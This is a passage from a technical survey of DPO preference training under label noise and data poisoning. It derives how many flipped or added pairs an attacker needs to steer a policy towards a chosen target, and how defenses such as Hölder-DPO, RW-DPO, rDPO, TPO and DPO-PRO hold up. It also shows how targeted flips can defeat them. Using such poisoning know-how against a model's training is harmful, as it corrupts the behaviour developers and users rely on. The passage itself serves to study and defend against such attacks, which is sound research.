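Suppose first that there is no other data, and let D be the distance from θ_ref to θ†. The penalty pulls the parameters towards θ_ref, and the new pairs must balance this pull at θ†. Taking the inner product of the zero-gradient condition with θ† − θ_ref shows that the pairs' contributions must sum to ΛD². A pair with DPO margin u at θ† contributes u/(1 + e^u). This is at most 0.278, at u ≈ 1.28, because a pair that the target policy already fits well contributes little gradient. The attacker therefore needs at least ΛD²/0.278 pairs.

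Nika and colleagues prove bounds of this form for a target region of radius r around θ†:

2⌈Λ(D − r)²/(2 · 0.278)⌉.

The upper and lower bounds have the same form but apply to different values of r, because converting between parameter distance and policy distance loses a constant. With Λ = 1, D = 10 and r close to zero, the formula gives 360 pairs, all with the same effect.

The attacker can need more pairs than the formula gives, because feature differences can have a length of at most 2. At β = 0.1, those 360 pairs need feature differences of length about 1.2, which is within this limit. For a target at distance 1, the formula gives four pairs, but each would need a feature difference of length about 8, four times the maximum. With differences of length 2, the attacker needs 12 pairs.

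Existing data complicates the count, because some of the N clean pairs may already push towards the target. Each can contribute at most 0.278, so the lower bound becomes the formula above minus N. With Λ = 1 and 160,000 pairs, it says nothing unless the target is more than 211 from θ_ref. The upper bound, in contrast, grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For r close to zero it is roughly

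(Nβ + Λ) · ‖θ† − θ̂‖ · (3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_ref‖)/0.278,

where θ̂ is the clean minimiser. If β = 0.1, Λ = 1, θ_ref = 0 and both ‖θ†‖ and ‖θ† − θ̂‖ are 1, this comes to about 172,000 added pairs, more than the original dataset.

The upper bound in this work shows only how many added pairs are enough, although Yang and colleagues cite the work as showing that an attacker must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset. The gradient argument for flips gives the lower bound that this claim needs. Each added pair has a gradient with norm less than 2β, so cancelling the clean gradient at θ† takes more than N‖∇F(θ†)‖/(2β) added pairs. For a fixed averaged gradient, this number is proportional to N.

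The penalty matters more if the developer fixes λ in the averaged loss. The same inner product then gives λD² ≤ 0.278 for the minimiser on any dataset. With λ = 0.001, the minimiser stays within 16.7 of θ_ref however many pairs an attacker flips or adds. This limit is tighter than the radius of 37 derived from the loss value.

Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with RLHF by dividing their lower bound on the pairs needed to attack DPO by their upper bound for RLHF. This ratio rises as the target moves away from the reference policy, so they conclude that DPO becomes relatively harder to attack. The ratio is informative only when the lower bound for DPO is positive, which requires a distant target or little existing data.

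Much of this difference comes from the penalty. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, a reward parameter ω produces the policy with θ − θ_ref = ω/β. The two methods then fit the same logistic regression, but for the same coefficient Λ, DPO's penalty on ω is 1/β² times as strong. At β = 0.1, an attacker therefore needs about 100 times as many poisoned pairs against DPO when there is no existing data. Making the reward model's penalty 100 times larger would remove this advantage.

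The number of added pairs needed to match one flip depends on the pair's margin at the target. A flip shifts the gradient by βv_i regardless of the target, but adding a reversed copy of the same pair shifts it by only βσ(z_i(θ†))v_i. If the pair's original margin at the target is zero, two reversed copies shift the gradient as much as one flip. If the margin is −3, it takes about 21 copies, because the target policy already fits the reversed label well. However, an attacker who adds pairs can choose their feature differences, while one who flips labels is limited to those of the existing pairs.

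## Infinitesimal contamination and losses that limit a pair's influence

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, have a narrower scope than the displacement bounds. They measure how fast the minimiser begins to move when a tiny fraction of corrupted pairs enters the data. Some modified DPO losses are designed to bring this rate close to zero for the least plausible labels.

### The influence function of DPO

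Let F be the average loss on clean data, with minimiser θ̂, and let G be the average loss on a set of corrupted pairs. If corrupted pairs make up a fraction ε of the data, training minimises (1 − ε)F + εG and yields parameters θ̂(ε). The influence function is the derivative of θ̂(ε) at ε = 0.

The gradient of the mixed loss is zero at its minimiser:

(1 − ε)∇F(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇G(θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives Hθ̂′(0) + ∇G(θ̂) − ∇F(θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian of F at θ̂. The last term is zero because θ̂ minimises F, so

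θ̂′(0) = −H⁻¹∇G(θ̂).

For log-linear DPO, a reversed copy of pair i has gradient βσ(z_i)v_i. Flipping an existing pair also removes its original gradient, so the estimated parameter shift for a set of flips is −H⁻¹b, where b is the gradient shift derived earlier. For random flips at rate ε, adding reversed copies and flipping existing pairs both give an estimate of −εβH⁻¹v̄.

### Where the linear estimate misleads

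In the example with ten annotators, eight of whom prefer A, the clean minimiser is 1.386 and the curvature there is 0.16. Each flip shifts the gradient by 0.1, so the linear estimate of the minimiser's shift is 0.1/0.16 = 0.625 per flip.

| Labels flipped | Linear estimate | True displacement |
|---|---|---|
| One, from A to B | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Five, from A to B | 3.13 | 2.23 |
| One, from B to A | 0.63 | 0.81 |
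| Two, from B to A | 1.25 | Infinite |

The estimate is too high in one direction and too low in the other, so it is not an upper bound.

For random flips, the linear estimate can be checked against an exact solution. If the policy can match the preference probability p of every pair, *ROPO* proves that flips at rate ε change the fitted probability to p + (1 − 2p)ε. This change is proportional to ε, but the change in the parameter is not. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, the fitted probability is 0.56, so the policy still favours A. The linear estimate moves θ by 1.5, past zero, which wrongly implies that the policy will favour B. The error is larger when curvature is low. With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the linear estimate of the displacement is 9.9, while the true value is 2.5.

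A neural network's loss may also have several minima. Retraining on slightly different data can then lead to a different minimum, and a derivative computed at the original one cannot predict that change.

### Redescending losses

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, derive this influence function for DPO and several variants, assuming a positive definite Hessian at the clean optimum. They then consider a flipped pair whose margin under the recorded label goes to minus infinity, so the label contradicts the model ever more strongly. DPO multiplies the pair's gradient by 1 − σ(z), which rises to 1, so the pair's influence approaches a limit that is generally not zero. Under IPO's squared loss, the influence grows without bound.

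A loss is redescending if the influence falls back to zero in this limit. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that all the earlier DPO variants they examine lack this property, including Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant. Their argument about Dr. DPO contains an error. Dr. DPO weights each pair by a power of σ(z), divided by the average of that power over the data. In their proof, the average is over flipped pairs only, which keeps the weights from all vanishing together. But the gradient at the start of the proof uses the average over all pairs, and with that average the weight of an extreme flip goes to zero.

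Their own proposal, Hölder-DPO, replaces the logistic loss with

ℓ(z) = −(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive exponent, 2 by default, and has nothing to do with the coherence of the feature differences. Ordinary DPO minimises a KL divergence between the observed labels and the model's preference probabilities. Hölder-DPO uses a different divergence, which gives little weight to observations that the model considers improbable. The exact divergence contains an integral over all possible pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the observed pairs and list this coarse approximation as a limitation.

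In their main theorem, the part of the influence function that depends on the flipped pair is proportional to the average of σ(z)^γ times the DPO gradient. If the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly with θ, this part goes to zero for extreme flips. The theorem omits terms that do not depend on the flipped pair. The proof also assumes that two parts of the clean gradient are each zero, although at an optimum only their weighted sum has to be zero.

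For the loss that they actually train, the chain rule avoids this difficulty. The gradient of one pair is

−γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ(1 − σ(z))² βv_i,

which vanishes as z goes to minus infinity. The loss is therefore redescending wherever it has a minimum with an invertible Hessian. The table gives the factor that multiplies βv_i in each gradient step.

| Margin under the recorded label | DPO | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
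|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |

At γ = 2 the loss is also symmetric, since ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = −1, so randomly flipping each label with the same probability, below one half, does not change the minimiser of the expected loss.

At γ = 2, this robustness also makes Hölder-DPO lose honest disagreement among annotators. When eight of ten prefer A, the expected loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of A grows, so it has no finite minimiser and pushes the predicted probability of A towards 1, as it would if all ten agreed. DPO would fit a probability of 0.8. At γ = 1, the Hölder-DPO loss is the squared error of the predicted probability, up to a constant, and its minimiser is again 0.8.

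### Estimating how many labels are wrong

After training, Hölder-DPO estimates the share of correct labels as

ξ = (average of σ(z_i)) × (Σ σ(z_i)^γ)/(Σ σ(z_i)^(1+γ))

and the share of wrong ones as 1 − ξ, or zero if that is negative. If the model gives every correct label probability 1 and every flipped label probability 0, the second factor is 1 and the estimate is exact. The developer then flags that share of the pairs, starting with the labels that the model finds least probable.

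The method assumes that, near the true parameters, the model assigns almost no probability to flipped labels. This assumption, called tail contamination, fails when comparisons are close. For example, suppose no labels are flipped, half the pairs are ties with σ(z) = 0.5, and the model is certain and correct about the rest. With γ = 2, the formula gives ξ = 0.83, which wrongly implies that 17% of the labels are flipped.

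Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on film reviews that GPT2-large continued, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They first removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, which favours the assumption, and then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and then began to level off. At a true rate of 40%, it depended heavily on γ:

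| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

A developer who does not know the true rate cannot tell from the estimate alone which γ to believe.

The gain in response quality also appeared in larger models trained on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to the reference responses 63% of the time after Hölder-DPO and 58% after DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65% and 60%.

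Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset were wrong, before any flips were added. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. When they read the removed examples, they often found harmful requests that both responses had answered. Neither response in such a pair is good, so reversing the label would not correct it, and the 25% is therefore not a count of flipped labels.

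### Giving every pair a reliability weight

Hölder-DPO reduces the push from a suspicious pair but never reverses it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO), from October 2026, can do both. It gives pair i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w_iσ(z_i) + (1 − w_i)σ(−z_i).

At w_i = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w_i = ½ the pair has no effect on training, and at w_i = 0 it trains the policy as if its label were reversed. A penalty on −log w_i is zero at full weight, rises as the weight falls, and then levels off, so full reversal has a finite cost. Training alternates between weights and policy:

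1. Fit ordinary DPO, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Divide all margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation.
3. Lower the weight of each pair whose scaled margin is below −c, where c is a chosen cut-off.
4. Retrain the policy with the new weights and return to step 2.

A second setting determines whether weights can reach zero. With c = 1 and this setting at 0.3, repeated updates keep a pair at full weight if its scaled margin is above −1, give it partial weight between −1 and −1.87, and reverse it below −1.87. With the setting at 0.005, no weight falls below 0.61.

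Any such method will sometimes misjudge whether a label was flipped, even if it knows the pair's true margin d exactly. With one annotation and equal prior odds that the label is correct or flipped, the error probability is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at d = 1 and 4.7% at d = 3. RW-DPO's first theorem shows that margins slightly above log N, where N is the number of pairs, are enough to identify every flip, but that identifying all of them becomes impossible as N grows if a fixed share of the margins stays bounded. For 160,000 pairs, log N is about 12.

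### What the theorems require of the initial fit

The consistency theorems for RW-DPO apply to log-linear policies and allow any set of pairs to be flipped, even a fixed fraction of the dataset. They require true margins that grow faster than log N, few pairs near a tie, and a cut-off c that shrinks to zero. They also require the initial DPO fit, trained on the corrupted labels, to point in the correct direction as N grows. Under these conditions, the direction stays correct and the share of wrongly weighted pairs goes to zero.

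The bound on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with every pass, so the theorems do not show that repeating the procedure helps. A separate result extends the theorems to some fixed cut-offs, including c = 1 with the second setting at 0.3, but not to the settings used for language models.

Random flips can satisfy the requirement on the initial fit. Suppose the feature differences have the same distribution in every direction, and each label depends only on how far its pair lies along the true direction. Rotating the features around that direction then leaves the expected loss unchanged, so a unique minimiser must lie on the true axis. Flips at a rate ρ below one half, independent of the features, preserve this symmetry. They multiply the average pull along the axis at the start of training by 1 − 2ρ, which stays positive. The fitted vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction.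 The paper states, without proof, that a similar result is expected for finite datasets.

Simulations with Gaussian features gave consistent results. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, the relative parameter error averaged 0.63 for DPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO. All the methods had nearly the same error in direction, between 21 and 22 degrees, so correction mainly reduced the error in the parameter vector's length.

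DPO's direction did turn when the features were skewed and the flips depended on one of them, with an error of 16 degrees at a 10% flip rate and 58 degrees at 40%. RW-DPO reduced the error to 14 degrees at the 10% rate but left it at about 59 degrees at 40%. Every method in these simulations was tuned on correctly labeled validation data, which a defender may not have.

### When a contradicted label is not an error

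Both methods treat a label as suspect when it contradicts the fitted model. Even if the model is exactly right, the reliability of this inference depends on the margin and the flip rate. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random and a label contradicts a true margin of size d. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label was flipped is 23% for d = 1, 69% for d = 3 and 94% for d = 5. At d = 1, most contradicting labels therefore record the annotator's actual choice. At a flip rate of 1%, the probability for d = 3 falls to 17%.

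RW-DPO had this difficulty in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. It flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs. At those three noise levels, respectively, only 24%, 40% and 50% of the flagged pairs were ones the experimenters had flipped, although some of the others may have been mislabeled in the original data. Because the flags are uncertain, RW-DPO reduces the weights of flagged pairs instead of reversing their labels.

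The resulting policies were still good. A reward model compared them with DPO trained on the unflipped labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

These win rates are weak evidence that finding the wrong labels caused the improvement. PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, did equally well, although it corrected flipped pairs no more often than would be expected by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. At a 30% flip rate, RW-DPO agreed with only 61% of unflipped test labels, compared with 65% for DPO.

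A more serious failure occurs when corrupted labels are the majority in part of the data, because the correct labels there then contradict the model. If an attacker flips four of the eight votes for A in the ten-annotator example, six of the ten labels favour B. DPO then gives A a probability of 0.4, but the minimiser of Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 gives it zero. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the majority opinion as the truth. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as reducing toxicity, but not for forming opinions, where they recommend distributionally robust methods that protect minorities.

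Flipping a minority of the dataset's labels can be enough to mislead both DPO and RW-DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives an example in which the attacker picks a false direction and flips exactly the pairs that the true and false directions rank differently. If the features are uniform on a ball and every honest label follows the true direction, flipping 10% of the labels this way makes them all consistent with a direction 18 degrees away. DPO is drawn towards the false direction, and RW-DPO stays near it because hardly any labels conflict with it. The paper calls its condition on the initial fit a genuine restriction on the contamination.

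### Why neither result bounds K chosen flips

An influence function describes how the parameters begin to move as ε increases from 0, but it does not determine how large ε can be before the estimate fails. The redescending property is even more limited because it concerns only flips with extreme margins. An attacker can choose pairs with margins near zero, where Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 gives the largest weight.

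With γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's gradient at the start of training is −0.375βv̄, which points in the same direction as DPO's. An attacker who can reverse v̄ therefore reverses the first step of both methods. If training continues in that direction, the correct labels get negative margins and lose their influence.

The displacement bound B/m does not apply to Hölder-DPO either. At γ = 2, its loss is concave at every negative margin, so no positive m holds over a training ball around θ_ref.

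RW-DPO's theorems allow many label flips chosen by an attacker, but only if those flips have not turned the direction of the initial DPO fit. A certificate for that fit could establish this condition, because the direction can turn only so far if the fit moves less than the distance from θ_ref to the clean solution. But with 384 trained directions, the bound for undefended DPO is uninformative once the attack fraction exceeds 0.12%. Sampling error alone also adds at least 12 degrees to RW-DPO's bound on the direction error after one pass, for 160,000 pairs and a guarantee that holds with about 90% probability.

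## Guarantees against random flips, arbitrary corruption and shifted preference distributions

If labels flip at random with a known probability, a corrected loss can remove the bias this causes. If someone chooses which K pairs to corrupt, part of the error remains however much data the developer collects. If future users may have different preferences from the annotators, training can minimise the worst loss over a set of distributions near the data. The theorems for these three cases bound different quantities, and several do not limit how far the parameters move.

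### Random flips at a known rate

Two results from 2024 are the starting point for much of the later work. One is the result from *ROPO* used above: with unlimited data and a policy that can match any preference probability p, random flips at a rate ε below 1/2 change the probability that DPO learns to p + (1 − 2p)ε. The size of this shift is

2ε|p − 1/2|.

With 20% of labels flipped at random, a preference probability of 0.9 shrinks to 0.74, while a tie stays at 0.5. The learned probability never crosses 0.5, so the flips weaken preferences without reversing them.

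This shrinkage also makes wrong labels hard to identify from their loss. In an example from *ROPO*, 30% of labels flip and annotators would otherwise prefer the better response 60% of the time. A clean pair is then certain to have a lower loss than a flipped one only once the model's predictions are within 4 percentage points of their final values.

The other result reverses the shrinkage. Chowdhury and colleagues call their method robust DPO, or rDPO. If z is the margin under the recorded label and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), the corrected loss is

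ℓ̂(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the margin under the correct label is z. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives ℓ̂(z), and flipped with probability ε, which gives ℓ̂(−z). In the average, the terms in ℓ(−z) cancel. What remains is ℓ(z) times [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), and that fraction equals 1. For z = 1 and ε = 0.3, the numbers are:

| Recorded label | Probability | DPO loss | rDPO loss |
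|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.313 | −0.437 |
| Flipped | 0.3 | 1.313 | 2.063 |
| Average | | 0.613 | 0.313 |

The average rDPO loss equals the clean DPO loss, but the loss for an individual label varies more.

Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). For a log-linear policy, random flips multiply the expected value of the average feature difference v̄ by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO undoes this shrinkage by dividing the observed average by 1 − 2ε.

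This correction can make the fitted preferences too extreme. In the example where eight of ten annotators prefer A, rDPO with ε = 0.1 fits a probability of 0.875. With ε = 0.2 it fits a probability of 1, which requires an infinite margin, and with ε = 0.3 the loss falls without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the parameters are bounded. Overestimating the flip rate also exaggerates preferences. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 30%, rDPO doubles the distance of every preference probability from 1/2, so 0.7 becomes 0.9.

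Their main theorem limits the distance to θ*, the parameter of the policy that generated the honest preferences. For a log-linear policy whose training pairs cover every direction, it gives, with high probability,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C / [β c (1 − 2ε) √λ_min(Σ)] · √(d/N).

Here C is an unspecified constant, c is the smallest value of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) that the parameter bound allows, and λ_min(Σ) again measures how well the pairs cover their weakest direction. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%, 10 at 45% and 50 at 49%, so keeping the bound unchanged takes 6.25, 100 and 2,500 times as much data. At 50% the labels carry no information. Zhou and colleagues point out that this factor matches a known lower bound on the error, so a better estimator cannot avoid it.

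The theorem also bounds the displacement. DPO trained on clean labels satisfies the same inequality with ε = 0, so by the triangle inequality the two sets of trained parameters are no further apart than the sum of their errors. Both errors go to zero as N grows.

In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data. DPO trained on the flipped labels reached 0.88. The experimenters had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and flipped the remaining labels independently, so the test conditions closely matched the theory's assumptions.

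An attacker who chooses which labels to flip violates the assumption that flips are independent. rDPO's correction then amplifies the attack, because it multiplies the gradient shift from each chosen flip by 1/(1 − 2ε). This is consistent with the larger policy shift that rDPO showed under a targeted attack on the Reddit data.

### Up to K labels chosen by an adversary

Zhou and colleagues analyse the corrected loss when an adversary can also set up to K labels. With ε = 0 the loss is ordinary DPO, so their theorem covers an undefended log-linear policy with bounded parameters. It limits the margin error, which is the difference between the trained and true margins, taken as a root mean square over the training pairs. Leaving out the confidence level and a small regularisation term, the bound is

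margin error ≤ (C/c) · [√(K/N) + √(d/N)].

The second term, √(d/N), is sampling error and shrinks as data accumulates. The first, √(K/N), depends only on the fraction of labels corrupted. With 1% of labels corrupted, 384 features and 160,000 pairs, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.049. Ten times as much data at the same corruption rate reduces the second to 0.015 but leaves the first at 0.1. The terms are equal when K = d, so here the corruption term is larger once the adversary controls more than 384 labels.

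The first term also limits how far a trained policy moves from its clean-trained version. A short derivation shows this with C = 1. Let a_i be the change in pair i's margin between the clean and corrupted solutions.

1. The slope of the loss changes along the line between the two solutions by at least c times the average of a_i² over all pairs.
2. The flips account for this change, and they contribute at most (1/N) Σ |a_i|, summed over the K flipped pairs.
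3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(K/N) times the root mean square of a_i over all pairs.
4. Dividing by the root mean square gives a margin displacement of at most √(K/N)/c.

This bound, unlike the one on parameter displacement, does not contain λ_min(Σ) or the number of features, so it remains informative for much larger attacks. If no margin in the training ball exceeds u, no margin can change by more than 2u, so the bound is informative as long as it is below 2u.

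| Largest margin u | Attack fraction at which the margin bound becomes empty | Limit for the parameter bound, 384 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.071% |
| 5 | 0.44% | 0.017% |
| 10 | less than one pair in 160,000 | less than one pair in 160,000 |

The difference arises because the margins barely change when the parameters move in directions where the feature differences hardly vary. The margin bound is not always better. In the ten-annotator example, it gives 2.1 for one flip from A to B, while the parameter bound gives 0.67 and the true displacement is 0.54. The margin bound also limits only the average change over the training pairs, so a few margins may change by much more.

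To bound parameter distance, Zhou and colleagues also assume uniform coverage, meaning that λ_min(Σ) is positive in the population. The corruption term is then proportional to (K/N)/(βcλ_min(Σ)), which is the displacement bound B/m with feature differences of length at most 1. The full bound adds a sampling error of order 1/√N.

Their analysis also shows why it matters whether an adversary flips labels before or after the random flips. Suppose a privacy mechanism flips 27% of labels at random. Correcting for these flips leaves the corruption term unchanged if the adversary acts first, but multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2 × 0.27), or about 2.2, if the adversary acts afterwards. Both results are upper bounds. Zhou and colleagues expect the extra factor to be necessary under uniform coverage, but think its square root may be enough without uniform coverage.

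The theorem converts the margin error into lost reward by multiplying it by a factor that compares the directions a policy uses with the directions the data covers. For DPO, this factor must be finite for every policy in the class. A version of RLHF that penalises uncertain rewards needs such coverage only for the policy it is compared with. With random flips alone, the result improves the general reward-loss rate for rDPO from N^(−1/4) to N^(−1/2).

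### Rewritten responses

Mandal and colleagues allow the attacker to rewrite responses as well as labels. Their guarantees apply to RLHF with a linear reward model and not to DPO. The method first fits the reward model to the (1 − K/N)N tuples that it explains best, a procedure known as trimmed maximum likelihood, and then trains a policy with an algorithm that tolerates corrupted data. With enough data, the lost reward depends on K/N in a way that varies with the coverage assumption:

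- Under uniform coverage, it is nearly proportional to K/N. The exact dependence is (K/N) · exp(√log(N/K)), up to constants.
- A weaker assumption requires coverage only in the directions that the target policy uses, relative to the data. The rate is then (K/N)^(1/4).
- A different assumption concerns the average features of the target policy, and gives a rate of √(K/N).

At K/N = 0.0001 these powers are 0.0001 (before the extra factor), 0.1 and 0.01, so the coverage assumption can matter more than the size of the attack. If K/N stays fixed, none of the bounds goes to zero as N grows.

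The theorem for uniform coverage also requires K/N to be at most one fifth of the coverage constant. With 384 features of length at most 1, that constant cannot exceed 4/384, so the theorem applies only with at most 333 corrupted tuples out of 160,000. The bound can be uninformative well below this limit. For K/N = 0.001, 95% confidence and the best possible coverage, its term for the reward model is about 580 times an unspecified constant, while rewards in this model differ by at most 39.

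Zhou and colleagues found an error in the proof for uniform coverage and argue that the correct bound must include the factor 1/c, which grows exponentially with the largest margin. The July 2026 revision by Mandal and colleagues has an exponential factor, but that factor depends on the length of the features and not on the size of the reward parameter, so it is unclear whether the revision fully resolves the objection.

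### Minimising the worst loss in a ball

Distributionally robust training bounds the loss on the clean distribution if that distribution lies in the ball of distributions around the observed data. Deriving a bound on the parameters from this also requires curvature in the loss.

Suppose the ball allows any K label changes and the observed data already contains K flips. The clean solution is one of the candidates that training considers, and at most 2K flips separate the clean labels from the worst ones in the ball. The robust solution's clean loss therefore exceeds the minimum by at most 2uK/N, and its distance from the clean solution is at most

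2√(uK/(Nm)).

This bound becomes vacuous at half the attack fraction that makes the bound for undefended DPO vacuous. Robust training may still help in practice, but this argument does not show that it reduces displacement.

### A chi-squared ball around each label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that a ball around the whole data distribution is too cautious, since the worst case may put weight on prompts that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves the texts alone and varies only the preference probability. Let q be the observed probability that the first response wins. The worst-case probability p maximises the expected loss subject to

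(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The loss is linear in p, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed interval, either p = q + √(ρq(1 − q)) or p = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), clipped to [0, 1]. The worst case is the end that disagrees more with the current policy. In effect, DPO-PRO adds a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) times the absolute margin.

For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.0625, the square root is 0.1, so p ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. As long as the policy favours A, the worst case is p = 0.7, and training fits that value. The table applies this to the ten annotators, and its last two columns give the loss on the clean labels, where eight of the ten prefer A.

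| Recorded votes for A | DPO's probability of A | DPO-PRO's probability of A | Clean loss, DPO | Clean loss, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no flip) | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| 7 (one vote flipped to B) | 0.700 | 0.585 | 0.526 | 0.604 |
| 9 (one vote flipped to A) | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.545 | 0.503 |

DPO-PRO helps when the flip makes the majority look larger and hurts when it makes the majority look smaller. With seven votes, its worst-case loss of 0.678 is a valid upper bound on the clean loss of 0.604. With nine votes, the policy is nearly optimal, but the guarantee does not apply because the interval from 0.825 to 0.975 excludes the clean value of 0.8. The worst-case loss is then 0.464, below the actual loss of 0.503.

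The interval narrows as q approaches 0 or 1. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, it has zero width and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO-PRO therefore gives no extra protection against flips in an ordinary preference dataset. The companion paper suggests averaging several votes, using probabilities from a language-model judge, or replacing labels of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and 0.1. But if a label that should be 1 is flipped and then replaced with 0.1, its interval includes 1 only if ρ is at least 9. At that radius every interval runs from 0 to 1, and the worst-case loss is lowest at zero margin, so the model learns nothing from the labels.

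### A cap on the flip probability

A method called TPO uses Wasserstein distance for the labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, set the cost of flipping a label to 1. The distance between a certain label and another label distribution is then simply the probability of a flip, so a ball of radius ρ allows each label to flip with probability at most ρ. The worst-case loss is

ℓ(z) + ρ · max(z, 0).

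When the margin z is positive, the worst case is a flip with probability ρ, which raises the expected loss by ρz. When z is negative, a flip would lower the loss, so the worst case is no flip. If ρ is below 1/2, the worst-case loss for one pair is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

This finite target keeps the displacement finite in a case where DPO's is infinite. When all ten annotators prefer A, flipping one label moves DPO's minimiser from infinity to 2.2. With ρ = 0.1, the same flip moves the minimiser of TPO's label term by 0.75, from 2.2 to 1.45.

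rDPO and TPO change the loss in opposite directions. rDPO rewards larger margins because random flips have made the preferences look weaker than they are. TPO penalises positive margins because the labels might be wrong. An older method, conservative DPO, adds εz to the loss, which matches TPO's penalty when the margin is positive. All three changes keep the gradient shift from a flip constant, and the chain rule gives its size:

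| Loss | Added to ℓ(z) | Gradient shift from one flip | At ε = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | βv_i | 1 × βv_i |
| rDPO | −εz/(1 − 2ε) | βv_i/(1 − 2ε) | 2.5 × βv_i |
| Conservative DPO | εz | (1 − 2ε)βv_i | 0.4 × βv_i |
| TPO, label term only | ρ · max(z, 0) | (1 − ρ)βv_i | 0.7 × βv_i |

The displacement bound B/m scales the same way if the clean and corrupted runs use the same modified loss. A smaller shift does not necessarily mean a better policy, because conservative DPO multiplies every label's contribution by 1 − 2ε, flipped or not, so an attacker's share of the total influence stays the same.

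The full TPO method also perturbs prompt embeddings and gives more weight to groups of pairs with high losses. Its theorem shows that the trained parameter approaches the best parameter for the worst-case objective at a rate of n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the size of the smallest group. This result covers sampling error and does not bound the distance to the clean DPO solution.

In a test of shifted preferences with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised average accuracy from 82.9% to 85.4%. The label term alone raised it to 83.3%, and perturbing prompts alone raised it to 85.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from perturbing prompts, which was not designed to handle changes in preferences.

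TPO's label term and DPO-PRO both assume that the uncertainty of each pair is limited separately. Neither can therefore represent an attack that flips a few selected labels with certainty and leaves the rest correct. In TPO, allowing for a label that is certain to be flipped requires ρ = 1, but the target margin is already zero once ρ reaches 1/2.

### Balls around the whole dataset

Xu and colleagues use balls around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, defined by Wasserstein distance in WDPO and KL divergence in KLDPO. For log-linear policies, they prove that the trained parameter approaches the best parameter for the worst-case objective at a rate of N^(−1/4). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better proof would give a faster rate.

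The constants in the WDPO theorem are large. With β = 1, 384 features, parameter vectors of length at most 1, the best possible coverage and 95% confidence, its bound on the error is 17 for 160,000 pairs. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the bound rules nothing out until it falls below 2, which takes about 880 million pairs.

The theorems also require every distribution in the ball to cover every direction, a condition that a KL ball can easily violate. If only 1% of the pairs vary in some direction, a distribution that drops those pairs has a KL divergence of just 0.01 from the original. A ball with a larger radius includes that distribution, which has no coverage in that direction, so the proof fails.

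As with TPO, the theorems do not bound the distance to the clean DPO solution. They also assume that the training pairs are independent draws from the distribution at the centre of the ball, which is no longer true once an attacker has chosen pairs to alter.

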